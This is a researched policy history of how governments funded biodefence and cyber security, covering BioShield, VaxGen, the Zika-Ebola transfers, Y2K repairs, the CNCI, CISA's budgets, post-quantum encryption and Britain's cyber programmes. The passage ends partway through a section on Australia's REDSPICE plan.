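A stockpiled vaccine protects people only until it expires. HHS had to buy 29 million doses of anthrax vaccine to keep at least 10 million in the stockpile. The armed forces could have given troops the older doses before those expired, but HHS and the Pentagon bought the vaccine with separate appropriations. HHS officials told congressional auditors that moving money between the departments might be a problem, though Pentagon officials disagreed. The departments eventually agreed to share their stocks. Sharing did not work for smallpox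 vaccine, because few people need it in a normal year. When mpox, a related disease, spread in the United States in 2022, the new smallpox vaccine was the best protection against it, but almost all of the 20 million doses had expired.

### The VaxGen contract

In November 2004 HHS awarded the first and largest BioShield contract to VaxGen, a small Californian company. HHS agreed to pay $877.5 million for 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine. The existing vaccine required six injections over 18 months, and officials wanted one that needed no more than three.

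GAO's *Project Bioshield* (2007) examined what went wrong. When HHS placed the big order, VaxGen was still in the early stages of developing the vaccine and had not worked out how to keep it stable or make it in large quantities. The company already had government contracts to do that work, but they were not due to finish for years. HHS officials said they had felt an urgent need to show the public that a better vaccine was coming. They had been 80 to 90 percent confident of success, but had not used any objective method to judge how far along the vaccine was. Industry experts told the auditors that even a large manufacturer could not have met the terms.

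VaxGen's managers understood that the odds were poor but signed the contract anyway. The company lacked specialists in vaccine stability, and key staff left during the work. The rules also changed after the contract began, when the Food and Drug Administration set out the tests a vaccine would have to pass before doctors could use it, unlicensed, in an emergency.

The vaccine proved unstable, and the regulator refused to let VaxGen begin a trial that the contract required by 18 December 2006. HHS cancelled the contract the next day. Bush signed a law to repair the programme that same day, as CIDRAP News' *HHS cancels VaxGen anthrax vaccine contract* (2006) noted.

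The government lost little money on the purchase itself. VaxGen had delivered nothing, so it kept only about $1.5 million, for security upgrades, and the other $876 million or so went back into the BioShield fund. But the country had waited two years without getting a vaccine. The auditors warned that other companies now doubted whether the government could state clearly what it wanted.

### Taking money out of the fund

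The 2006 law let HHS pay up to half of a contract's value in stages before delivery. It also created the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), an HHS office that pays companies to test and develop promising drugs. BARDA needed a budget, and the BioShield fund had a large unspent balance. Congress had expected HHS to commit about $560 million a year, but HHS averaged $290 million through 2012.

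Congress took money out of the fund in seven different fiscal years:

| Fiscal year | $ million | Where it went |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 5 | Cancelled |
| 2005 | 20 | Cancelled |
| 2009 | 275 | Drug development (BARDA) |
| 2009 | 137 | Pandemic influenza |
| 2010 | 305 | Drug development (BARDA) |
| 2010 | 304 | Basic research at NIAID |
| 2011 | 415 | Drug development (BARDA) |
| 2012 | 415 | Drug development and administration (BARDA) |
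| 2013 | 202 | Drug development (BARDA), estimate to 27 March |
| Total | 2,078 | |

This came to 37 percent of the original fund. The ring-fence bound only HHS, because a Congress can set money aside for ten years but cannot stop a later Congress from changing the law.

Congress considered taking more from the fund. The Congressional Research Service's *Project BioShield* describes a 2010 House vote to cancel up to $2 billion of it to offset the cost of disaster relief and summer jobs, but the enacted law left out the cancellation. The Senate reportedly considered using the fund to pay for legal settlements with Native Americans and with people who had accused the Agriculture Department of discrimination. Congress also refused President Obama's requests to use the fund for influenza drugs, a military vaccine factory and an investment company for small biotechnology firms.

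Industry representatives objected that each withdrawal made the promise to buy less believable, and so made it harder for companies to raise money from investors. Their argument is sound in principle, since the ten-year fund existed to free companies from depending on future appropriators. But about 78 percent of the withdrawals went to BARDA, which spent the money developing drugs against the same threats. A company with a half-tested drug may gain more from funding for tests now than from a promise to buy the drug in eight years. HHS argued that these transfers would give it more products to buy later.

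The fund was also tempting because any money that HHS had not committed by the end of fiscal 2013 would expire. By early 2011, HHS would have had to commit $1 billion a year to use up the original sum. Appropriators could therefore pay for BARDA without raising spending or taking money that anyone was about to use, and the drug makers who lost out could not point to a particular cancelled order.

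Congress renewed BioShield in 2013 but went back to voting money for it each year, which is what companies had wanted to avoid.

### Borrowing from Ebola to fight Zika

In early 2016 the Zika virus was spreading through the Americas. Mosquitoes carry it, and infection during pregnancy can cause severe brain damage in the baby. On 22 February the Obama administration asked Congress for about $1.89 billion in emergency funding, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Zika Response Funding* (2016).

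Republican leaders said the administration should first use money left over from the Ebola epidemic of 2014 and 2015. In April the administration agreed to redirect $510 million of it. On 8 April it notified Congress of the details for $295 million from foreign aid funds. The Congressional Research Service records that $80 million of the $295 million went to Ebola work at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). That left $215 million for Zika and related foreign aid work.

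The budget director, Shaun Donovan, and the health secretary, Sylvia Burwell, said they still needed the full request. They warned that without it agencies could not make vaccines, buy diagnostic tests or control mosquitoes through the rainy season (PBS, *White House to transfer Ebola funds to combat Zika virus*).

On 18 May 2016 the House passed a bill that provided $622 million to fight Zika and took most of it from Ebola accounts. The Senate voted the next day for $1.1 billion. On 23 June the House approved a compromise at the Senate's figure, but Senate Democrats blocked it because it took money from other health programmes and would have kept a family planning group in Puerto Rico from receiving grants. In mid-July Congress left for a seven-week recess. Two weeks later Florida reported the first people infected with Zika by mosquitoes in the continental United States.

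On 11 August, with vaccine money running out, the administration moved another $81 million within HHS, the Congressional Research Service reports. Some of it came from medical research and programmes for poor families. By then, officials had found almost $700 million in existing accounts, according to KFF, a health policy research organisation, and wanted Congress to repay the money taken from Ebola funds. Both houses passed a $1.1 billion supplemental on 28 September, in a law that also temporarily funded the rest of the government. Obama signed it the next day, 220 days after the request.

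The new and borrowed money totalled about $1.8 billion, close to what Obama had requested in February. But almost two-fifths of it came from programmes that already had other work to do, and the new law did not provide enough to both pay for the planned Zika work and repay the Ebola accounts in full. The CDC had also taken about $44 million from state and city emergency preparedness grants, so some health departments lost staff or training money while preparing for Zika.

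Nobody has shown how many infections the delay caused. New cases in Puerto Rico, the worst-hit part of the country, peaked in August, so the supplemental came too late to pay for most of the mosquito control that might have mattered there. Some delay to decide how much was needed might have been reasonable, but legislators had settled on $1.1 billion by June. From then on they disputed only contraception and which accounts should pay.

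### The "Bank of BARDA"

HHS officials had meanwhile been moving preparedness money in a way Congress had not approved. In January 2021 the Office of Special Counsel, an independent federal agency that handles whistleblower complaints, told the President and Congress about it. Its *HHS Misused Millions of Dollars Intended for Vaccine Research, Emergency Preparedness* (2021) said the misuse had gone on for a decade.

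BARDA was part of a larger HHS preparedness office, which had used BARDA's appropriations to cover its own costs. *Federal officials misappropriated millions earmarked for biomedical research*, an ABC News report carried by WEIS Radio, lists office furniture removal, news subscriptions, legal services and the salaries of people who did not work for BARDA. According to CBS News' *Millions earmarked for vaccine research was misappropriated, watchdog says*, senior officials did this so routinely that they called it the "Bank of BARDA".

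Axios' *OIG* (2021) reported that the investigation found a violation of the Purpose Statute, which requires agencies to spend money only for the purposes Congress approved. The practice had continued under both Obama and Trump. The Trusted Professional's *Office of Special Counsel* reported that Henry Kerner, the Special Counsel, urged Congress and HHS to stop the use of emergency health money "as a slush-fund for unrelated expenses".

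The diversions took millions of dollars from a budget of hundreds of millions, so they probably did not decide whether any major drug succeeded. They do show how weak a ring-fence can be when the officials who manage the account also benefit from breaking it. The Office of Special Counsel said the whistleblower traced the practice back to fiscal 2010, when BARDA was funded largely by transfers from BioShield. Some money may therefore have started as a guarantee to vaccine makers, moved legally to BARDA and ended up paying for office expenses. An official who wanted to use BARDA's money this way openly would have had to persuade Congress.

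### Why Congress did not fund the pandemic plans

Congress funded the response to Covid-19 much faster than it had for Zika. On 24 February 2020 the Trump administration asked for $2.5 billion and proposed taking $535 million of it from Ebola programmes. Congress rejected the transfer and provided $8.3 billion, which Trump signed on 6 March, eleven days after the request. Over the following year Congress approved more than $4 trillion in relief, nearly all of it borrowed.

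Very little of that was for the next pandemic. In March 2021 President Biden proposed $30 billion for preparedness as part of a larger plan for jobs and infrastructure. In September the White House published a detailed programme, *American Pandemic Preparedness*, to develop vaccines, drugs and tests much faster. It estimated that the programme would cost $65.3 billion over seven to ten years and asked for about $15 billion to start.

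Democrats tried to pay for the first part in a reconciliation bill, which they could pass without Republican votes. They cut the preparedness money as they shrank the bill to win over doubtful members of their own party. The version the House passed in November 2021 contained roughly $10 billion for preparedness, mostly for the everyday work of public health departments. Senator Joe Manchin, whose vote the Democrats needed, rejected the bill in December. The smaller reconciliation law of August 2022 focused on energy, taxes and drug prices and left out pandemic preparedness.

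In March 2022, Biden asked for even more in his 2023 budget, which included $81.7 billion for HHS over five years, or about $16 billion a year. He proposed it as mandatory spending, which does not depend on annual appropriations and so would not have competed with other programmes. But it needed a separate law, which had no prospect of getting 60 votes in the Senate. In the 2023 appropriations act, Congress instead gave BARDA, BioShield and the national stockpile a combined $365 million more than the year before.

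Timing explains part of this. The White House published its full programme in September 2021, six months after the last big Covid-19 relief law passed. By then, Congress had finished its emergency spending, inflation was rising, and Republicans were asking why agencies needed more money when they had not spent what they already had. Voters' preference for relief over preparedness probably also weakened support for the programme, as did bitter arguments over masks and vaccines, which made public health agencies less popular with one party than they had been in 2001.

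Congress could not agree to move existing money either. In March 2022 House leaders tried to provide $15.6 billion for Covid-19 vaccines, tests and treatments, taking about $7 billion of it from aid that Congress had promised to the states. Members whose states would have lost money revolted, and the leaders removed the whole $15.6 billion from the bill within a day. That June, a few months after proposing $81.7 billion for future pandemics, the administration took about $10 billion from testing and other Covid-19 work to buy vaccines and treatments.

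In June 2023 Congress went further and cancelled about $27 billion of unspent Covid-19 funds through the Fiscal Responsibility Act, part of a deal over the legal limit on federal borrowing. The Congressional Budget Office expected this to reduce spending by only about $11 billion, because agencies would never have used much of the rest. The law spared around $5 billion for developing better coronavirus vaccines and treatments, but it took the last $400 million from a five-year, $1 billion programme to hire disease investigators for state and local health departments. In normal times these investigators trace the contacts of patients with syphilis or tuberculosis, and they are among the first staff a health department needs in an epidemic.

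### Annual budgets again

For 2024 Congress gave BARDA about $1.0 billion, BioShield $825 million and the stockpile $980 million, and the full-year stopgap for 2025 kept those amounts roughly the same. After inflation, BioShield's funding was about a tenth less than the $560 million a year that Congress had planned in 2004. An appropriation also does not guarantee that officials will keep buying what they had planned. In August 2025 HHS wound down 22 BARDA projects worth nearly $500 million. The projects were on mRNA vaccines, the kind that had worked fastest against Covid-19.

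HHS's appropriation for 2026 became law as part of Public Law 119-75, and the current stopgap generally continues its programmes at the same rate. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education* recommends $209.9 billion in ordinary annual spending for the 2027 bill, which has to cover schools, medical research and much of the rest of the civilian government. At their 2024 size, the three biodefence programmes would take just over 1 percent of that. The committee's summary also lists $1 billion of emergency money, all of it to help poor households with energy bills.

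## Computer risks in the United States: from the year 2000 problem to AI-assisted attacks

Officials knew exactly when the year 2000 problem would arrive, unlike the start of an epidemic. For decades programmers had saved memory by storing years as two digits, so that 99 meant 1999. After midnight on 31 December 1999, many programs would read 00 as 1900. A program that subtracted a pensioner's year of birth from the current year would calculate the age of someone born in 1930 as minus 30. Some failures came early. In the mid-1990s a Michigan grocer's tills crashed whenever a customer paid with a credit card that expired in 2000.

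### Repairing the date fault

Federal agencies paid for the first year 2000 repairs from existing funds, most of which they reprogrammed from other purposes. GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (1999) gives reported costs of about $72 million in fiscal 1996, $830 million in 1997 and over $2.7 billion in 1998, a total of about $3.6 billion.

Nine of the 24 largest agencies did not track what they spent on repairs, so it is hard to say exactly who lost this money. The Interior Department told the auditors that nobody had required it to keep track. But the auditors could identify some of the delayed work. The agency that ran Medicare, the health insurance programme for older people, delayed all or part of seven changes that Congress had ordered in 1997. Congress postponed 13 tax provisions because the Internal Revenue Service needed its programmers for repairs. The housing department suspended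 work on three important systems. Agencies seem to have paid for repairs largely by putting off their own computer projects, which was easier than taking money from groups with lobbyists.

By the spring of 1998 this was no longer enough. The Treasury and the Federal Aviation Administration told appropriators that tight budgets were holding up repairs. Nextgov's *Year 2000 bug nets $2.25B funding boost* (1998) reported that the appropriators responded by proposing a central fund of new money. That October, Congress voted $2.25 billion for civilian agencies and $1.1 billion for the Pentagon. Both sums were emergency spending, outside the legal spending caps of the time. The government had just recorded its first surplus in almost thirty years, so it did not have to borrow.

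The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) decided which agencies got the civilian money. By May 1999 it had released $1.724 billion in six batches, including $602 million for the Treasury, and had given the Pentagon $935 million in one payment. Congress kept an informal veto. OMB set aside $13.65 million for the Energy Department but never released it, because the House Appropriations Committee thought the planned use was not appropriate for emergency funds.

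Agencies are tempted to use a fund like this for ordinary costs. Several told GAO that they had used emergency money to make up for reductions in their regular budget requests, some of which were unrelated to the year 2000 problem. By OMB's count, the Treasury and Transportation departments spent about $144 million of their emergency money on other things. About two-fifths of the civilian money was for a category made up mainly of new personal computers and network equipment. Some of the old machines could not be repaired, but the agencies would have had to replace most of them within a few years anyway.

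The agencies' estimate of the total cost rose from $2.3 billion in February 1997 to $8.7 billion in May 1999. OMB's estimate was lower, at $8.05 billion, partly because it left out money that Medicare might need if its systems failed.

### Success or waste

Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. The most serious American failure was probably at the Pentagon, which could not process pictures from some of its spy satellites for several hours. Many people concluded that the experts had exaggerated the risk.

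The economist John Quiggin made the best case for this view in *The Y2K Scare* (2005). Some countries and many small firms and schools had started late and spent little, yet they also had few problems. If the fault had been as dangerous as governments claimed, they should have suffered more than those that had prepared. Quiggin thought it would often have been cheaper to wait and repair whatever broke.

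Defenders of the spending reply that the comparison is unfair. Countries that spent little generally depended less on old custom software. They also bought commercial software that its makers had already fixed for American customers, and because they started late, they could copy methods that others had paid to develop.

This reply is convincing for the systems that mattered most. Nobody else was going to repair the Internal Revenue Service's programs, and a tax agency that waited for them to fail could have spent months sending out wrong bills. Quiggin's argument is stronger for office computers, where a failure would have been a nuisance that a technician could have fixed the same week. The government was therefore probably right to spend several billion dollars, and probably wasted some of it, though the missing cost records make it impossible to say how much.

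The repairs also delayed work on protecting computer systems from deliberate attack. GAO listed computer security among the needs that had grown while agencies were fixing date problems, and warned that it would require more money. No one faced a deadline for providing that money, and the President's council on the year 2000 problem closed within months.

### The secret initiative of 2008

The next large programme began in January 2008, after foreign hackers had repeatedly broken into government networks. President George W. Bush signed a classified order creating the Comprehensive National Cybersecurity Initiative. The administration wanted to reduce the number of connections between federal networks and the internet, watch those connections for intruders, and improve intelligence on who was attacking.

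Nextgov's *Cost of cybersecurity initiative to triple, panel reports* (2008) put the initiative's cost at $17 billion, nearly three times the original $6 billion. According to Aftergood's *HPSCI* (2008), a note for the Federation of American Scientists, the House Intelligence Committee called it the largest single initiative in the next year's budget. This suggests much of the money went to intelligence agencies, above all the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own. The Department of Homeland Security, which was supposed to defend civilian agencies, got a much smaller share. Congress gave its cyber division about $115 million extra for 2008, and the department asked for roughly $83 million more for 2009.

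Members of Congress objected mainly to the initiative's secrecy. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Report 110-335 on National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2009* praised the administration for acting but complained that "virtually everything about the initiative is highly classified". The committee argued that the United States could not deter attackers with abilities it refused to describe. The House committee worried that private companies, which own most of the networks the country relies on, could not help with a plan they were not allowed to read.

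The Senate committee also objected to what the money would buy. It concluded that some of the largest projects would mainly support foreign intelligence in general, and that the initiative would look much more modest without them. It recommended scaling back parts of the programme. If the committee was right, some of the $17 billion was intelligence spending presented as cybersecurity, a more popular cause.

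Secrecy also hurt the programme's supporters politically. Gregory Garcia, formerly the senior cyber official at Homeland Security, said in 2009 that "there was too much classified", according to Nextgov's *The Comprehensive National Cybersecurity Initiative* (2009). President Obama kept the initiative and published a summary of its twelve parts in 2010, but not a full budget, so nobody outside the government can say which programmes, if any, lost money to it. Parts of the initiative have lasted. *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that in September 2026 Congress again extended the legal authority for the National Cybersecurity Protection System, which monitors traffic on civilian agencies' networks.

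### How CISA grew

In November 2018 Congress created the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, or CISA (separate from CAISI, the AI testing centre). CISA helps civilian agencies, states and companies defend their computers, and also advises on the physical security of places such as chemical plants and schools. The law mostly relabelled an existing part of Homeland Security, giving it higher status but no new money.

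The money came after a private security firm discovered in December 2020 that Russian intelligence had hidden malicious code in an update to network software made by SolarWinds, a Texas company. About 18,000 customers had installed the update, and the intruders had used the malicious code to enter nine federal agencies. The government's monitoring system missed them because it looked for signs of known attacks.

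In March 2021 Congress gave CISA $650 million in a Covid-19 relief law, which Democrats passed through reconciliation. This was a one-off sum of new money, but CISA's regular budget rose to take its place:

| Fiscal year | CISA's regular budget, $ billion (approximate) |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 1.7 |
| 2021 | 2.0 |
| 2022 | 2.6 |
| 2023 | 2.9 |
| 2025 | 2.9 |
| 2026 | 2.6 |
| 2027 (House committee's bill) | 2.4 |

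More attacks helped keep it there. In May 2021, for example, criminals forced the shutdown of a pipeline that supplied much of the East Coast's fuel, and drivers queued for petrol.

### Why Republicans cut it

CISA also came into conflict with President Trump, who dismissed its first director, Christopher Krebs, after Krebs publicly contradicted Trump's claims of fraud in the 2020 election. Republicans later accused the agency of censorship because it had passed on reports of false claims about elections to social media companies. In 2024 the Supreme Court rejected a lawsuit over such contacts because the plaintiffs could not show that the government had caused them harm. The court did not decide whether the contacts were lawful.

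When Trump returned to office, his administration said CISA should go back to its core work of protecting networks, and proposed cutting its 2026 budget by $495 million. A House subcommittee at first agreed to cut only $134 million, as MeriTalk's *House Panel Softens CISA Budget Cut to 4.6%* reported. The House eventually passed a bill that cut almost $300 million, according to SC Media's *House OKs Homeland Security spending legislation*. The dispute over elections cannot explain cuts of that size, because ending the election security programme would have saved only about $40 million. The administration and its allies also said that CISA duplicated work done elsewhere. Some CISA programmes probably did, but the claim is hard to check without a list of the contracts and posts involved.

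CISA's staff shrank faster than its budget. Starks (2026) reported in *Dems seek top-to-bottom assessment of CISA workforce* that about 1,000 people, nearly a third of the workforce, had left by September 2026. That month, three senior House Democrats introduced a bill that would order the agency to work out how many people it needs. In 2025 the department had also reassigned some cyber staff to immigration work, which moved people from one danger to another without any vote on the budget.

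Congress had meanwhile made rehiring some of these staff part of the 2026 deal. Federal News Network's *DHS spending bill bolsters staffing at CISA, FEMA, Secret Service* (2026) reported that January's agreement included money for "critical" posts. But CISA shares an appropriations bill with the immigration agencies, and a dispute over how those agencies treat people delayed it for months. The Department of Homeland Security went through a record funding lapse before the bill became law on 30 April 2026, according to *Homeland Security Appropriations*, from the budget newsletter fedbudgetguy.

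AFCEA's *U.S. Administration Proposes $707 Million Cut in CISA Programs* reported that the administration asked to cut another $707 million from CISA for 2027 and end its election security and school safety programmes. Clark and Mannix (2026), in *This cybersecurity agency is supposed to protect U.S. elections*, wrote that this could mean 900 more layoffs. The House Appropriations Committee again gave the administration part of what it wanted, approving a bill in June with $2.4 billion for CISA. Democrats described this as a cut of more than $250 million. According to CyberScoop's *Hill Dems hammer GOP for $250M CISA budget cut*, Republicans defended the bill as making "strategic reductions" to redundant or duplicative work, and pointed to $31 million for hiring people to counter China and other adversaries. Democrats replied that attacks on hospitals, schools and local governments were increasing.

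The House Appropriations Committee's *Committee Approves FY27 Homeland Security Appropriations Act* (2026) says the bill is "reallocating" $100 million from earlier appropriations to CISA's main work. The announcement does not name the programmes that would lose the money. If it comes from balances that CISA would not have spent, no programme loses anything and "reallocating" is too strong a word. The committee also adopted an amendment against using federal money to monitor or influence lawful speech, so the argument of 2020 was still affecting the bill.

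If Congress enacted the committee's figure, CISA's budget would be almost a fifth below its 2025 level before inflation.

### The autumn of AI-assisted attacks

In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI tools. The House committee had approved its bill three months before the rise began, and by early December Congress had not passed a full-year homeland security law for 2027. CISA was running on the stopgap at roughly its 2026 level, so the attacks had not yet changed its budget.

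They had changed what politicians said about it. After Democrats won control of both chambers in the November elections, Starks (2026), in *What Democratic control of Congress means for cybersecurity*, asked the members in line to lead the homeland security committees about their plans. Senator Maggie Hassan said Congress needed to "reverse these cuts". Representative Bennie Thompson wanted CISA to restore its staff quickly because of the "scale and velocity" of AI-assisted attacks, and to extend grants for state and local defences. Neither mentioned how much money was needed or which programme it should come from. Both would lead authorising committees, so the appropriators would still have to find the money. The administration gave little sign of its intentions. Its nominee to run CISA, Michael LoSapio, avoided questions about budget and staffing at his confirmation hearing, according to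 Geller (2026), in *Trump's CISA director pick ducks questions about budget, staffing, priorities*.

More money would not necessarily have stopped the attacks. The British agency said the attackers used existing techniques, but faster and more cheaply, and that good ordinary security would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. There is still a case for spending more, because small water companies and town councils often know what to do but have nobody to do it, and helping them is much of CISA's job. Even a generous budget would take time to work, because CISA would first have to recruit and train replacements for the people it lost.

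The first decision will probably be to postpone again. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026), which the Appropriations Committee's chairman offered in December, would extend the stopgap funding to 19 March 2027. It includes full-year funding for veterans, military construction and Congress, but not for Homeland Security.

### Paying for new encryption

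Encryption raises the question of payment in a form closer to the year 2000 problem. Much encryption relies on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in a useful amount of time. A large enough quantum computer, which uses quantum physics to do certain calculations much faster, could solve some of them. Post-quantum encryption relies on different problems that should be hard even for a quantum computer. The danger starts before anyone builds such a computer, because a spy can copy encrypted files now and read them once one exists.

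In a July 2024 report, the White House estimated that moving the most important civilian systems would cost about $7.1 billion between 2025 and 2035, in 2024 dollars, but warned that the figure was very uncertain. The estimate excluded the military and intelligence networks known as national security systems. By comparison, the year 2000 repairs cost around $15 billion in 2024 dollars over about five years. The early estimate for those repairs nearly quadrupled in 27 months, once agencies had looked at what they owned.

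GAO's *Quantum Computing* (2026) assessed 24 federal agencies on three kinds of preparation, including listing their vulnerable encryption and working out the funding they need, and found that none had finished all three. Many had no process for identifying the cost, so they were unlikely to have asked Congress for the right amount. The report, released in October, is a public version of one GAO gave the government in September 2025, and some agencies may have caught up since.

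In June 2026, OMB ordered agencies to start moving to quantum-proof encryption in phases and to send it their plans (Kelley 2026, *OMB issues instructions for agency migration to quantum-proof encryption*). On 2 December, the NSA urged operators of national security systems to move faster, ahead of a 1 January deadline (Otto 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their unreleased AI models had found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. Officials saw no immediate threat, and the companies said the newer American post-quantum standards were not affected. But the government had planned its spending around the arrival of quantum computers, perhaps in the 2030s, and AI may now weaken the old encryption sooner.

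An OMB order cannot provide money, and Congress does not appear to have created a central fund like the one of 1998. Each civilian agency must therefore pay mainly from its own technology budget, as agencies did for the first three years of date repairs. The Technology Modernization Fund, which finances the replacement of old government systems, could help, but encryption projects would have to compete with other replacement projects for its money. The stopgap allows up to $2.85 billion for national security systems, which may cover part of the work on military and intelligence networks, but it is unclear how much, if any, will go to encryption.

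Some equipment that agencies buy today may be impossible to secure later, the NSA warned in an advisory that *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) covers. An agency that delays the change to save money may therefore have to buy the same equipment twice. The stopgap's ban on new projects makes this harder to avoid, unless an agency can treat the change as part of its normal maintenance. Under the December amendment, most departments would have to wait until at least March.

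## Cyber security budgets in Britain, Australia and Europe, 2010 to 2026

In 1998, the United States created a central fund to fix computers affected by the Year 2000 bug, which had a fixed deadline. Britain set up a central fund in 2010 for cyber security, a risk with no end date, and renewed it in 2016 and 2021.

### New money in a year of cuts

David Cameron's coalition government took office in May 2010 with the largest peacetime deficit in British history. That October it published a defence review and a four-year spending review. In his *Statement on Strategic Defence and Security Review*, Cameron told the House of Commons that the defence budget would fall by 8 percent after inflation. The Army would lose 7,000 soldiers and about 40 percent of its tanks and heavy artillery. The Navy would reduce its frigates and destroyers from 23 to 19, and the Air Force would retire its Harrier jets.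 Cameron also cancelled the Nimrod patrol aircraft, which had already cost more than £3 billion. In the same speech he promised "over half a billion pounds of new money" for a national cyber security programme.

The full sum was £650 million over four years, and £50 million of it was not new. The Intelligence and Security Committee, the parliamentarians who oversee Britain's intelligence agencies, reported in 2011 that the £50 million came from the agencies' own budget, which was itself falling by 11.3 percent after inflation. GCHQ, the agency that intercepts communications, had to move it from other work. The agencies still gained far more than they gave up. According to the National Audit Office's *The UK cyber security strategy* (2013), they were due to receive £384 million of the £650 million, and the Ministry of Defence £90 million. (The National Audit Office examines government spending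 for Parliament.)

The defence cuts were far too large to have been made to pay for the cyber programme. An 8 percent cut to a £33 billion defence budget is worth about £2.6 billion a year, while the programme's budget was £210 million in its most expensive year. Cameron attributed the defence cuts to the deficit and to a £38 billion gap between the ministry's planned purchases and what it could afford. Silicon UK's *Cameron Pledges £650m To Cyber Defence Strategy* reported that cutbacks in government computing would support the programme, but the official accounts describe the money as additional without identifying a source. When a government is cutting almost everything, each new commitment makes the other cuts slightly deeper, but nobody can identify which programme lost the £600 million, so it counts as new money.

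Ministers justified the programme almost entirely as protection. Mark Phillips, who had attended many of the meetings that shaped it, told the BBC that building the ability to attack other countries' computers was one of its "two unstated objectives" (BBC News' *Is UK doing enough to protect itself from cyber attack?*). American senators had made a similar complaint about their own government's secret initiative in 2008. The published accounts do not show how much was spent on attack, because much of the agencies' work falls under a single heading, the ability to detect and defeat the most advanced threats. Spending under that heading was £253.8 million of the £434.1 million the programme spent in its first three years.

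In 2013 the Treasury added £210 million for a fifth year, enough to keep the programme's budget level in cash terms (The Register, 2013). This brought the total to £860 million. In its *Update on the National Cyber Security Programme* (2014), the National Audit Office praised the programme's financial control but could not work out what the government as a whole spent on cyber security, because departments did not record it separately from other computing. Some departments could therefore have cut their own security spending without anyone knowing when the central money arrived.

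### A loan to counter-terrorism

In November 2015 George Osborne, the chancellor of the exchequer, announced a second, larger cyber security plan, worth £1.9 billion over five years. Defence spending was no longer shrinking. SC Magazine's *UK defense spending on cyber threats increased* reported that planned equipment spending would rise by £12 billion over ten years, although the Ministry of Defence would lose almost 30 percent of its civilian staff.

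Most of the plan's money, £1.3 billion, went to a new National Cyber Security Programme run by the Cabinet Office. The National Audit Office's *Progress of the 2016–2021 National Cyber Security Programme* (2019) found that the Treasury had fixed the sum before anyone had written the strategy it would fund. The Cabinet Office never wrote an overall business case setting out the programme's purpose, its expected cost and the alternatives considered, and nobody had worked out whether £1.9 billion was enough.

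This made the programme's money hard to defend when ministers wanted it for something else. In the first two years, the Treasury lent or transferred £169 million to other work, 37 percent of the programme's planned spending.

| New use | £ million | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Counter-terrorism | 100 | Loan without interest, due back by 2021 |
| Foxhound, a secure computer network for government | 35 | Permanent |
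| Verify, a system for proving one's identity online | 34 | Permanent |

This reallocation took money away from the newer danger. The 2017 terrorist attacks in Britain cannot explain most of the decision, because more than half of the loan, £57.5 million, came out of the 2016-17 budget, and that financial year ended nine days after the first attack.

The transfers delayed parts of the work to find out who was attacking British computers and how. More disruption followed in 2018, when the Treasury asked for up to £10 million more for Verify just as the Cabinet Office was approving the year's cyber projects. Approval to spend came two months late, and departments could then spend only up to 90 percent of their existing allocations. At least four departments postponed or reduced their plans. That year the National Cyber Security Centre, which the programme had created in 2016, delayed more of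 its work on understanding the threat, which left the government less able to see what attackers were doing.

The Cabinet Office rated the risk that it would have to fund wider security work as "very severe". In response, it planned to meet the Treasury regularly so that it would hear of these funding requests sooner.

The loan has a reasonable defence. The National Audit Office noted that the programme also lacked the capacity to do everything it had planned, so some of the money might have gone unspent or been wasted. Lending it moved the spending to later years, when the programme would have more staff, at a cost of about £4.6 million in inflation. The money for Verify is harder to defend, because Verify was an ordinary computing project that was already in trouble and whose main purpose was to let people use government services online.

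The programme still achieved some things. In 2017-18 the new centre's tools blocked 54.5 million fake government emails. Britain's share of the world's phishing attacks, which trick people into revealing passwords or opening harmful links, fell from 5.3 percent in June 2016 to 2.2 percent in December 2018. In early 2019, however, the Cabinet Office was highly confident of meeting only one of the strategy's twelve goals by 2021, and nothing the programme had built was funded beyond that year.

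### Departments spend it on something else

In its 2021 spending review, the British government announced £2.6 billion for cyber security and for replacing or repairing old computer systems, including £1.6 billion for individual departments. A later review found that the departments had received only £1.3 billion.

In April 2024, security officials told ministers that some departments had significantly reduced their cyber improvement programmes to fund other priorities, according to the National Audit Office's *Government cyber resilience* (January 2025). High inflation meant that every department's budget bought less than planned. Besides lack of money, the officials blamed a shortage of skilled staff, problems with contractors and slow approvals.

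Departments seem to have protected the most urgent work, which was probably right. By March 2024 they had full funding to deal with 49 of the 63 old systems they considered most dangerous, but only 59 of the other 165. The remaining systems were still a risk, as an attack on the British Library had shown in October 2023. Criminals broke into the library's network, stole data and destroyed some of its servers. Old equipment let them reach more of the network and slowed the recovery, and the library was still rebuilding its systems in January 2025.

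An audit recorded the amount of the Treasury's loan to counter-terrorism, but the departments' choices are much harder to trace. A department need not announce that it has postponed a security upgrade to pay for something else, and the National Audit Office gave no total for the money involved. Any rules on how departments could use the £1.3 billion were evidently too weak to keep it for security.

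The government has responded by supervising departments more closely. In January 2026 it published a Government Cyber Action Plan backed by more than £210 million. It told the UK Parliament in a statement that a central unit would hold departments to account for their security. The plan's funding is about a sixth of what departments received in 2021, though it may add to money already in their budgets. Later in the year the security minister announced another £90 million, after the National Cyber Security Centre had dealt with more than 200 nationally significant incidents in a year, over twice as many as the year before (UK government's *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026* (2026)).

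Military computing has fared better. Computer Weekly's *Cyber and digital get over £1bn to enhance UK's national security* reported that the June 2025 defence review planned more than £1 billion for a new cyber command and a network to help troops find and strike targets. The network has little to do with protecting hospitals or benefit offices, although it often appears under the same heading, "cyber and digital".

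### Australia cancels its drones

Australia's conservative government announced REDSPICE (resilience, effects, defence, space, intelligence, cyber and enablers) in its March 2022 budget, with an election due within two months. The government promised A$9.9 billion over ten years to double the size of the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's equivalent of GCHQ, and triple its capacity for attacks on foreign computers.

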